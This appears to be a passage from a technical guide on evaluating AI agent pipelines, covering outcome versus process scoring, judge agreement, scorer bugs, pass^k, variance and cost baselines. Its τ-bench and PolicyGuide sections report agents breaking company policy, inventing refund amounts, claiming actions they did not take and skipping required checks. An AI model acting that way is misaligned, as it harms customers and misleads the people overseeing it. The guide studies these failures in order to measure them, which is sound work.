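Evaluators disagree about whether a run should pass if it reaches the right result through the wrong steps. Anthropic generally prefers to grade what an agent produced, because checking for a fixed sequence of steps can fail valid solutions that the test's designers didn't foresee. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives similar advice for complex tasks, but also recommends checking that the chosen steps were safe.

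Cao and colleagues make the case for scoring the process. They ran three models on τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, four times per task, and then applied a stricter rule to the successful runs. A run kept its pass only if the agent met six conditions:

- its actions complied with the company's policy
- it described the policy accurately
- its claims about its actions matched what it had done
- it reported data accurately
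- it respected the customer's wishes
- it answered the customer's questions

GPT-5 judged whether each run met the conditions.

| Model | Retail: passed | Retail: passed without violation | Airline: passed | Airline: passed without violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes included a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. On the retail tasks, Mistral ranked ahead of Kimi by final result but behind it under the stricter rule.

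Judge errors probably don't explain that reversal. Cao and colleagues checked all 131 successful airline runs with a flagged violation and confirmed about 95%. In a separate sample of 150 flagged errors, they confirmed 89%. If 11% of the retail runs that lost their pass had lost it wrongly, Mistral's rate would rise from 16% to about 22% and Kimi's from 27% to about 31%. However, GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models being evaluated, and these checks provide little information about the violations it missed.

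The violations also vary in seriousness. An invented refund amount can cost the customer money, while a slightly inaccurate description of a rule may have no effect. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats all violations as equally disqualifying.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) measures a narrower kind of violation, in which an agent changes a booking or order without first looking up information that the policy requires it to check. With a standard agent, this happened in 25.4% of successful changes in passing airline runs and 47.6% of those in passing retail runs. The final state can be correct even when the agent skipped the check, because the customer may have been entitled to the change, but the same omission could cause a wrong refund for another customer.

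There is also good evidence against following a reference route too closely. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks that left out legitimate alternatives. In the related τ²-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that led to a better solution for the customer, but it failed the task as written. (The airline might have been less pleased.)

Much of the disagreement comes from treating mandatory and optional steps alike. A payment needs human approval even if it turns out to be correct, because the approval is meant to catch incorrect payments. But searching for the policy before reading the invoice may just be the order the test's designer had in mind. An evaluator should enforce required approvals and prohibitions throughout the run, and otherwise accept any route the pipeline takes.

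A reference route can still help with diagnosis. The AuditKIT library lets an evaluator list several valid routes and compares the run with the route that fits it best. Arora and colleagues call this an optimistic measure because the library chooses the route after the run. They use a check of the final state as the main result and keep the route scores as diagnostics.

### How well judges read traces

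Code can check whether an approval came before a payment. Evaluators often use a judge for questions that code can't answer, such as whether a letter explains a decision fairly. Long traces make judging harder. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Its judges must work out which subgoal each step serves and whether the step makes progress, which depends on the agent's earlier steps.

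Raw agreement can make a judge look much better than it is. *AgentLTL* (2026) compared a formal check with a DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge that read each question, trace and answer. Both assessed whether the trace supported the answer, and they agreed on 77.6% of 1,917 traces. But the formal check approved only 20.9% of the answers and the judge only 6.4%. Two scorers approving those shares at random would agree on

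0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936 = 75.4%

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.09

The figures published in *AgentLTL* imply that the judge approved about 123 answers, and that the formal check approved only about 47 of those. This doesn't support the paper's interpretation that the judge is stricter, requiring everything the formal check requires and more. The two scorers mostly approved different answers, and the comparison alone can't show which of them was right.

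Judges can do much better on other tasks. *WorldBench* (2026) compared three judges with human assessments of 400 items from agent tests in several languages. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.81 for the individual judges and 0.84 for their majority vote. The judges were slightly too lenient but ranked the agents in the same order as the humans. The criteria gave credit for well-formed work and allowed small factual errors, so they were probably easier to apply than a rule that the trace must support every claim.

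More judges don't always help. In a study that Caban cites, a single GPT-4o-mini judge agreed with human annotators more closely (kappa 0.567) than a group of three models did (0.432). A check for matching text had a kappa of 0.049 with the annotators, and two humans had a kappa of 0.835 with each other.

For some tasks, human experts also disagree. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how agents plan scientific experiments. For individual traces, judge and expert scores correlated at 0.590 in one comparison and 0.723 in another, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.651. The judge was therefore about as consistent with the experts as they were with each other, but none of these correlations is high enough to put much trust in a single run's score.

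The evidence about the effect of length is less direct. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) found that a language model's reports on traces got worse as the number of steps grew, and that 74% of the reports scored zero under a strict criterion. Writing a report differs from giving a verdict, but both require the model to find the relevant steps. A judge may also prefer a trace just because it is longer. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for this by adding useless repeated steps to a trace and checking whether the judge prefers the longer version.

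An evaluator should measure a judge's errors in both directions. If *q* is the true share of good runs, *t* the share of good runs that the judge passes, and *f* the share of bad runs that it passes, then

reported pass rate = q × t + (1 − q) × f

With *t* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20, a system with 90% good runs scores 87.5% and one with 60% scores 65%, so a real difference of 30 points shrinks to 22.5. The evaluator can correct the scores by solving the formula for *q*, but only if the judge has the same error rates for both systems. Those rates may differ if one system's traces are much longer.

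To estimate *t* and *f*, human experts need to label both runs that the judge passed and runs that it failed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) has a good design for this, in which three experts independently labelled 100 runs using the same information as the judge, without seeing its verdicts. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality and letting each judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. If a check of the final state contradicts the judge, AuditKIT keeps the check's result and records the disagreement.

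### Errors in the scoring software

A program that scores runs can be consistent and still wrong. Caban gives the example of a check that looks for "Paris" in the answer to a question about the capital of France. It would accept an answer that says Paris is not the capital. Repeating the check wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would make the same mistake every time.

Berriche and colleagues found 15 kinds of failure in an audit covering ten models and 48,662 questions. One model scored 0.3% when the program required an exact match and 80.0% when the answer only had to begin correctly. When they standardised the procedure, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Their procedure can also make errors, because it uses a language model to extract and judge the answers. The audit covered only cybersecurity tests, so these effects may be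 larger or smaller elsewhere.

Other evaluators have found similar problems. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where the reference answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed several faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, it scored 95%. On a sentiment-labelling test, Arora and colleagues raised Llama-2-13b's score from 58% to 91% just by extracting the label from the text around it.

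It is hard to know how common such errors are. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 16,560 issues that users and developers had reported for 57 evaluation tools, and 8.3% were scoring errors. This doesn't mean that 8.3% of scores are wrong. Many scoring errors may never be reported, because a score that is a few points too low can look plausible, whereas a crash is obvious.

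Before scoring a real pipeline, the insurer can test the scorer on runs with known results. The scorer should pass a correct run and one that takes another valid route. It should fail a run that does nothing when the claim requires a payment, and a run that underpays by €300. Anthropic also recommends reading traces and their grades regularly, since the grader may have failed a good solution.

### Multiplying three validities

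Even a correct score for each run may not measure what the evaluator wants to know. The test claims may be unusual, or a simulated policyholder may behave differently from a real one. Caban proposes to combine these problems with judge errors in a single bound:

V_total ≤ V₁ × V₂ × V₃

V₁ measures how closely the test tasks match the intended mix of tasks. It is 1 minus the total variation distance, which is the share of one mix that would have to change to match the other. V₂ measures agreement between results with simulated users and results with real users. V₃ measures agreement between scorers, or between a scorer and a human reference. If the three values are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, their product is 0.42.

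Caban calls the bound an unproved heuristic that assumes independence. Several small problems can indeed add up to a large one, but the formula has more serious difficulties than the missing proof.

Suppose each V is the share of test cases that a source of error leaves intact. If the errors are independent, the product is the exact share of intact cases, not an upper limit. The upper limit is the lowest of the three values, here 0.70, as with a pipeline's clean runs. When models from one provider generate the tasks, simulate the users and judge the results, their errors may fall on the same cases. The true share can then be higher than the product, although Caban says the product remains an upper limit.

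In Caban's definition, V₁ compares two mixes of tasks, while V₂ and V₃ are agreement coefficients, which can be negative, so the three values aren't shares of the same thing. Evaluators also can't test the bound directly, because the paper doesn't define V_total in a way that they could measure separately.

If V_total means the accuracy of the final score, the bound can fail. Suppose half of an insurer's real claims are for water damage and half are for theft, but the test has 80% water damage and 20% theft. V₁ is then 0.70. If the pipeline handles 90% of each kind correctly and the other two values are 1, the test still gives the correct success rate, 90%. The mismatch distorts the score only if the pipeline handles one kind of claim better than the other.

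Caban doesn't calculate V_total for any of the paper's five benchmark configurations. Three benchmarks use a fixed program as the scorer, so there is no second scorer and V₃ is undefined. A fourth has no published comparison between its scorer and humans. The two entries for τ-bench also combine a V₁ from airline tasks with a V₂ from retail tasks, so multiplying them wouldn't describe either domain.

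The paper's suggested limits therefore have little support. It advises against using scores for important decisions without independent validation if the product is 0.50 or less, and recommends redesigning the evaluation if it is 0.30 or less. The separate measurements are more useful than their product. An insurer can't identify the problem from a product of 0.42, but it knows what to fix if it finds a large gap between simulated and real policyholders. It can also test the whole evaluation by having experts assess a random sample of real claims and comparing the success rate they find with the test's.

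## Repeating runs and comparing systems

Suppose the insurer has decided how to score a run and tries its pipeline once on each of 50 test claims. The pipeline passes 40, or 80%. Repeating the test with nothing changed could easily give 37 or 43, and a new set of 50 claims could shift the result further. The insurer needs to know how much chance affects this result before it approves the pipeline or compares it with another one.

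### Why the same input can end differently

A language model normally draws each word at random from the likely candidates, so two runs on the same claim can diverge within a sentence. At temperature zero the model always takes the most likely candidate, but its output can still vary because of rounding errors in its calculations, which depend on the hardware and on how the provider groups requests for processing. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding error can change which one the model picks.

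Pipeline runs can also vary because a search returns different documents after an index update, a tool times out, or a small change in one stage's output switches the run to another path. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), three runs by the same model on one business-software task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1, although the software started from the same state each time.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), using SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in real software. They combined three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings into 12 configurations and ran each one ten times on all the tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. Within a configuration, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero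 didn't remove the gap. One agent using Qwen3-32B solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. A team that got these two scores before and after editing a prompt would probably report an improvement of 5 points.

The runs usually diverged early. For one agent, the first difference appeared at a median of the 5th token at the model's recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature zero. One pair of runs at temperature zero matched for the first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

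Scores vary less between runs when a system solves almost everything or almost nothing. If an agent solves 98% of 500 tasks and its results on different tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its scores can't exceed 0.6 percentage points. The configurations that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved between 16% and 64%, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points. Current models' scores would probably vary less on the same tasks, and more on tasks hard enough to challenge them.

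### Mean success, pass@k and pass^k

*Mean success* is the average share of runs that succeed. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* runs of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed, both averaged over the tasks. Researchers developed pass@k for code generation. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where an agent should handle the same request correctly every time.

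Two claims pipelines can both have 80% mean success, even if one is erratic and the other predictable. The erratic pipeline has an 80% chance of success on every claim, while the predictable one always succeeds on the same 80% of claims and always fails on the rest.

| Measure | Erratic pipeline | Predictable pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@4 | 99.8% | 80% |
| pass^4 | 41% | 80% |

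pass@k is the right measure when someone or something can pick out a correct result from several attempts. A programmer can run tests on four versions of a program and keep one that works. For the insurer, a pass@4 of 99.8% is worth little unless it can tell which of four proposed payments is correct.

pass^k matters when the same request comes up repeatedly and different answers would cause trouble, for instance when two neighbours with identical storm damage compare their letters. But if each claim goes through the pipeline once and the insurer wants to know how many payments will be wrong, mean success is enough. On 1,000 claims, either pipeline would make about 200 mistakes.

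Pass^4 is the chance that four runs of the same task all succeed. It is easily confused with the chance of handling four customers' claims in a row without a mistake, which is 0.8⁴ = 41% for both pipelines when the claims are drawn at random.

The two pipelines also need different fixes. If the erratic pipeline's runs are independent, running it five times and taking the majority result would raise its success rate to about 94%. Repeated runs wouldn't help the predictable pipeline, but the insurer could find out which claims that pipeline fails on and send them to a human.

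To estimate these measures, suppose a task has *m* runs, of which *c* succeeded. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* runs from *a*, and is zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formulas give the results one would expect from drawing *k* of the *m* recorded runs at random. The evaluator calculates them for each task and averages over the tasks. With 8 successes in 10 runs, pass^4 is 70/210 = 33%.

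Raising the observed success rate to the power *k* overstates pass^k on average, as Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) explain in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. For the same ten runs, this shortcut gives 0.8⁴ = 41%, but it ignores the uncertainty in the 8 out of 10 result. If the true chance of success is 80%, the shortcut averages 47% over many sets of ten runs, while the formula above averages the correct 41%.

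The formula needs at least *k* runs per task. When *k* is larger than the number of runs, Tironi and colleagues estimate how the chance of success varies across tasks, using one or more Beta distributions (flexible curves between 0 and 1), then calculate pass^k from that estimate. They tested this on maths and science questions with 80 recorded runs each. When they used ten runs to predict pass^60, their average error was 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for the shortcut. With *k* or more runs, the direct formula was more accurate. The method also can't make up for a shortage of tasks. With 30 tasks and five runs of each, its 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

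Real systems fall between the erratic pipeline and the predictable one. The table shows results for two agents from Bjarnason and colleagues. The last column gives what pass^5 would be if every task were equally hard for the agent.

| Agent's model | Mean success | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass^5 with equally hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10% |

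Both agents solved some tasks every time and others never, so their pass^5 is far above the last column. The same is true of GPT-4o in the original τ-bench study. It solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and about 25% in all eight of eight runs, but if the tasks had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%. Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points in their introduction as the largest gap between the optimistic and the pessimistic measure, but in their results section this is the largest rise from one attempt to five. DeepSWE-preview's gap between pass@5 and pass^5 is larger, at 37.4 points.

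### More tasks or more runs

An evaluator who can afford 500 runs has to choose between many tasks and many runs of each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test tasks as a random sample from all the tasks that the system might face, and splits the uncertainty of the average score into two parts. With *n* tasks and *m* runs of each,

variance of the mean = B / n + W / (n × m)

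*B* is the between-task variance, which measures how much the chance of success differs from task to task. *W* is the within-task variance, which is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the tasks, where *p* is each task's chance of success. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

More runs per claim reduce only the second part. The predictable pipeline has a *B* of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and a *W* of zero. With 50 claims and ten runs of each, its standard error is √(0.16/50), or 5.7 points, the same as with one run of each. An evaluator who treated the 500 runs as independent would calculate √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, and report 80% ± 3.5 instead of 80% ± 11. For the erratic pipeline, 1.8 points would be correct because its *B* is zero.

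Most systems have some of both. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *B* 1/12 and *W* 1/6. The table shows what 500 runs would achieve for such a system.

| Tasks | Runs of each task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 5 | 3.4 points |
| 250 | 2 | 2.6 points |
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 points |

Running 500 tasks once each gives the best estimate of mean success for the same number of runs. However, someone has to write a correct answer for every new claim, which can cost much more than rerunning an old one. One run per task also doesn't measure pass^k or how much the system's results vary on the same input. A reasonable compromise is to prepare as many tasks as the insurer can afford and run each one a few times.

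The same arithmetic applies to published results. DeepSWE-preview's single-run scores, in the table of agents above, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the 500 tasks are a random sample, the full standard error of one run is about 2.1 points, so the choice of tasks must also contribute about 1.5 points. Averaging ten runs would lower the standard error only from 2.1 to about 1.6 points, at ten times the cost.

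Whether *B* belongs in the calculation depends on the conclusion being drawn. An insurer predicting results on future claims has to include it, but a researcher asking only whether an agent's average on these 500 tasks has changed can leave it out. Bjarnason and colleagues leave it out when they calculate how many runs of the whole benchmark each agent needs. At the median variation they observed, detecting a 2-point difference 80% of the time takes nine runs per agent, and a 1-point difference takes 36. A difference detected this way might not hold on other tasks.

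The evaluator can average each task's runs and then calculate the standard error from those averages. Lowering the temperature to get steadier results is a bad idea unless the system will also operate at that temperature. In Miller's example with yes/no questions, temperature zero would turn every chance above 50% into certain success and every chance below it into certain failure. *W* would disappear, but *B* would triple from 1/12 to 1/4. The average can change too. In one of the two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at temperature zero.

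### Tasks that resemble one another

The variance formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but test tasks often come in groups. An insurer might test a pipeline on 50 claims, five from each of ten policies. If the pipeline misreads a policy, it may get all five of that policy's claims wrong. In the extreme case, where it gets either all or none of each policy's claims right, the test has only ten independent observations, and the standard error at 80% success is 12.6 points instead of 5.7.

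Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for every pair of tasks in the same group:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores of two different tasks in one group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated the clustered standard error for Anthropic models on three public tests. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, it was three times the ordinary standard error. On MGSM, which has the same maths problems in several languages, it was 1.9 times as large, and on the reading test RACE-H it was only 1.1 times as large.

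Repeated runs of one task also form a group, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, uses clustered standard errors. Ignoring this kind of grouping seems to be a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the true uncertainty 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

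A hierarchical model goes further and estimates the effect of each level of grouping. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, describe a framework for this from the UK AI Security Institute. For the insurer, a simple version would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = overall level + effect of the claim type + effect of the individual claim

where *p* is the chance of success. The model estimates all the effects together, so results for one claim type also inform the estimates for the others. This is known as partial pooling. Suppose the pipeline succeeds on 80% of claims overall, and the spread between claim types suggests giving that average the weight of ten observations. A claim type with 3 successes out of 3 would then get an estimate of (8 + 3)/(10 + 3), or 85%, instead of 100%. With 60 out of 60, the estimate would be (8 + 60)/(10 + 60), or 97%, because there is much more evidence.

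Luettgau and colleagues recommend such models especially for expensive tests with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, where conventional methods can be unreliable. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applied the framework to agent runs. The best-fitting model grouped tasks by benchmark. Adding a level for subject area made the fit slightly worse, so a more detailed hierarchy isn't always better.

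The main objection to hierarchical models is that the evaluator has to assume which effects exist and how they are distributed, and a poor choice can distort the results. NIST, the US standards agency, compared a closely related type of model with methods that need fewer assumptions. When the model was specified well, it gave similar accuracy estimates and estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that when the amount of data changed, a hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning changed only a quarter as much as estimates from resampling whole groups. For an insurer with several hundred claims and one overall question, clustered standard errors will usually be enough. A hierarchical model is more useful if the insurer also wants estimates for 15 claim types with a handful of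 claims each.

### Failures too rare to show up

Some failures, such as sending one customer's medical records to another, are serious enough to matter even if they are very rare. If a failure has probability *q*, the chance of seeing none in *N* independent runs is (1 − *q*)^N. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 runs, that chance is 4.9%. Seeing no failures in 300 runs therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An insurer with 100,000 claims a year could still have up to about 1,000 failures a year.

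If none of *N* runs fails, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*N*, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. The ordinary standard error doesn't help here because it is zero when every run succeeds.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the insurer gets its 300 runs by running each of 30 claims ten times. If failure depends entirely on the claim, there are only 30 independent observations, and a failure rate of up to 9.5% remains possible. Missed failures also raise the upper limit. If a judge detects only 80% of failures and flags none in 300 runs, a rate of up to about 1.2% remains possible. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Feng and colleagues have worked out how to correct for an imperfect judge when certifying that a failure rate is below a tolerance.

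The insurer could find some rare failures sooner by testing many claims from the days around a policy renewal, when choosing the wrong year's wording is most likely. The failure rate in that sample would not be the rate in normal use, but the insurer could estimate the normal rate by weighting the results according to how common such claims are.

### How reliable current agents are

In February 2026, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University proposed a broader set of measures in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Their twelve metrics, in four groups, are based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, which requires web browsing and work with files, and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out tasks with known errors. Each model attempted each task five times under normal conditions, and again with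 reworded requests, changed data formats and simulated tool failures.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the current results. Accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%. The other scores are on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Group | What it measures | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar results, actions and costs over repeated runs | 0.69–0.84 |
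| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, formats change or someone rewords the request | 0.84–0.99 |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | How rarely and how mildly the agent breaks rules | 0.77–1.00 |

Overall reliability is the average of the first three groups and ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They conclude that reliability has improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy has risen steadily. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

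The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer their makers' latest models, so the tracker doesn't show whether the pattern has continued.

For repeated runs, the most relevant metric is outcome consistency. With *p̂* as the share of a task's runs that succeed, it is the average over tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)² = 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂)

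A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. The scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. After correcting for the small sample of five runs per task, this implies that two runs of the same task disagree on success between 8% and 28% of the time. The first version of the paper used a formula that gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all agree. Readers noticed the mistake, and the current results use the corrected formula.

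Outcome consistency depends partly on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe the metrics as independent of it. A system that always fails is perfectly consistent. The least accurate agent in the tracker, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.55. A model that goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time becomes less consistent, even though it has improved. A flat trend in consistency is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. pass^k doesn't have this drawback, because it never falls when a task's chance of success rises.

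The high robustness to tool failures also needs a caveat. The test software triggers a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published code, it then makes up to three recovery attempts itself, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore return a fault to the agent. By contrast, agents had to handle every reworded request themselves, and their scores on those requests differed more clearly between models.

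The ranking supports only limited conclusions because there are just 26 airline tasks. However often one repeats the runs, the standard error of an 80% score can be as high as 7.8 points. The results for each benchmark also come from a single agent program. A pipeline with a fixed order of steps may be more consistent than these agents. That would fit with the larger reliability gains on τ-bench's structured tasks, but the study didn't test it.

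### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

When an insurer compares an old pipeline with a new one, it should test both on the same claims and analyse the difference for each claim. Some claims are hard for both versions, and this shared difficulty cancels out. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

SE(difference) = √(SE²(A) + SE²(B) − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation)

where the correlation is between the two systems' scores on the same tasks. Suppose the insurer runs both versions once on 200 claims:

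| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 150 | 10 |
| **Old version wrong** | 20 | 20 |

The old version is right on 80% of claims and the new one on 85%. If the insurer ignored the pairing, the standard error of the 5-point difference would be 3.8 points. With pairing it is 2.7, which gives a 95% interval from −0.3 to +10.3 points. The new version is probably better, but the test doesn't quite rule out that it is equally good or slightly worse. If the true difference is 5 points and the claims are typical, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 460 claims.

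Comparing two systems' separate confidence intervals is a poor substitute for computing an interval for the difference between their scores. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes a Bayesian alternative to pass@k, advises declaring a difference only when the separate intervals don't overlap. This rule avoids many false alarms but also misses real differences. If two systems score 80% and 86% with standard errors of 2 points each, their 95% intervals overlap, yet the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero even without pairing. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) instead recommends reporting an interval for the difference. Its software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

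Testing more versions raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If a developer runs independent tests on 20 prompt edits that have no effect, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. *evalci* therefore corrects for all the comparisons an evaluator makes, including those that would otherwise go unreported.

### A single strong call as the baseline

A new pipeline can be better than the old one and still be a waste of money. In *The Coordination Tax and the Heterogeneity Dividend*, Zettl and Gosmar (2026) compared pipelines with the simplest alternative, one call to a strong model. They used 50 tasks that ask for a single Python function and 85 that ask for a class, a larger unit of code with several connected functions. The strong model was Claude Opus 5.5, and the cheap one was Claude Haiku 5.5, which costs one-fortieth as much per token.

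The study tested six designs, running each three times on every task, for a total of 2,430 runs. Three of the designs were pipelines with a planner, a coder and a reviewer, and the reviewer's output was the final answer. One pipeline passed messages directly between the stages, and another used the Open Floor Protocol, a standard for communication between agents. The third, the mixed pipeline, also used the protocol, but with the cheap model as planner and reviewer. Another design, the router, used the cheap model to choose which of the two models should answer.

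| Design | Functions solved | Classes solved | Cost per solved class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong call | 100.0% | 90.2% | $0.029 |
| One cheap call | 98.7% | 52.5% | $0.002 |
| Router | 98.7% | 55.3% | $0.009 |
| Pipeline, strong model | 100.0% | 89.4% | $0.088 |
| Pipeline with protocol, strong model | 100.0% | 87.8% | $0.090 |
| Pipeline with protocol, mixed models | 100.0% | 77.3% | $0.043 |

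The pipelines with the strong model in every stage cost 3.2 times as much as a single strong call, took 3.2 times as long and solved no more tasks. Zettl and Gosmar averaged the three runs of each task before comparing designs, so the uncertainty reflects 135 tasks rather than 2,430 runs. For the pipeline without the protocol, the difference in success over all tasks was −0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −3.2 to +2.5, so a large benefit is unlikely on tasks of this kind. Before collecting data, they predicted that the pipeline with the protocol would solve more of the class tasks than a single call. It solved 2.4 points fewer, a difference that could be due to chance.

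The pipeline cost more because its stages processed more text. It generated almost three times as many output tokens as the single call, and it read almost five times as many input tokens because each stage needed the context again. The protocol itself added 7.2 milliseconds per handover, about 0.1% of the pipeline's total time.

Using a cheap model for some stages can make up for this. Let α be the pipeline's output tokens divided by those of the single call, *f* the share of the pipeline's output tokens that the cheap model writes, and *r* the cheap model's price divided by the strong model's. If output tokens make up most of the cost, the pipeline is cheaper when

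α × [(1 − f) + f × r] < 1, or f > (α − 1) / (α × (1 − r))

Since *f* can't exceed 1, this is possible only if α is below 1/*r*. If the cheap model is half the price, a pipeline that more than doubles the output can't break even. At the prices in this study, the limit is a factor of 40.

The mixed pipeline cost 27% more than the single call, although the formula had suggested it would be cheaper. With an α of 2.95 and an *r* of 0.025, the cheap model had to write at least 68% of the output for the pipeline to be cheaper, and it wrote 74%. But that α came from the pipeline that used only the strong model. Haiku reasoned at greater length in the same roles, which raised α to 4.10 and the necessary share to 78%. A developer who uses the formula should therefore measure α with the models that the pipeline will use.

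If a pipeline costs as much per attempt as a single call but solves fewer tasks, it has a higher *cost per solved task* (total spending divided by the number of successful runs). By this measure, the mixed pipeline cost about 39% more than the single strong call over all 135 tasks.

But cost per solved task treats a failure as costing nothing beyond the computation. The cheap call looks excellent on the class tasks, at $0.002 per solved task, although it fails on almost half of them. If every failure costs an additional amount *L*, because someone has to notice and fix it, the average cost of a task is

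cost of the run + (1 − success rate) × L

With the figures in the table, the strong call is cheaper once *L* exceeds about 7 cents. For an insurer that underpays a policyholder by €300, *L* is well above that.

Choosing a model for each task looked more promising than choosing one for each stage. Always using whichever of the two single calls solved a task more often would give a success rate of 94.3% over all tasks, about the same as the strong call alone, at half the cost per solved task. This is an optimistic limit because the choice is based on results from the same runs. The actual router reached only 71.4% because it sent most of the class tasks to the cheap model, which often failed them.

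These were short, self-contained coding tasks, probably familiar to the models from training, and the single call received everything it needed in the prompt. The strong model solved every function task by itself, so no pipeline could have done better on those. Both models came from the same company. A planner or reviewer might be more useful on longer or vaguer tasks, which Zettl and Gosmar didn't test.

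The insurer's situation is different because no model can know a policyholder's current excess without looking it up. A fair baseline for the claims pipeline would be one call to a strong model, given the same documents and the policy wording found by the same search. Other ways to spend the pipeline's budget would also be worth testing. For the price of one run of Zettl and Gosmar's pipeline, a team could make three calls to a strong model and compare the answers.

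## Finding the stage behind a result

Suppose a claims pipeline passes 85% of its tests. The manager can use that figure to decide whether to deploy it, but the developers can't tell from it how to fix the failures in the other 15%. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection against benchmarks for coding agents. A run on one task can take hours and yields little more than a pass or a fail. If it fails, the developers may have to change one component at a time and repeat the test, which slows every round of improvement.

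The paper lists results for Claude Opus 4.6 in nine agent programs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The model solved 58.0% of the tasks in one program and 79.8% in another. The difference can't come from the model, which was the same throughout, but the scores aren't enough to tell whether it comes from the prompts, the tools or the retry rules.

Gorinova and colleagues would keep whole-run scores, which they agree reflect real use. They draw a comparison with software testing, where programmers use unit tests to check individual parts and integration tests to check whether the parts work together. Likewise, a team can use whole-run scores to decide whether to deploy a pipeline and stage scores to diagnose problems. This division is sensible, although they argue for it without measuring how much faster a team improves its system when it has stage scores.

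### Three meanings of "responsible"

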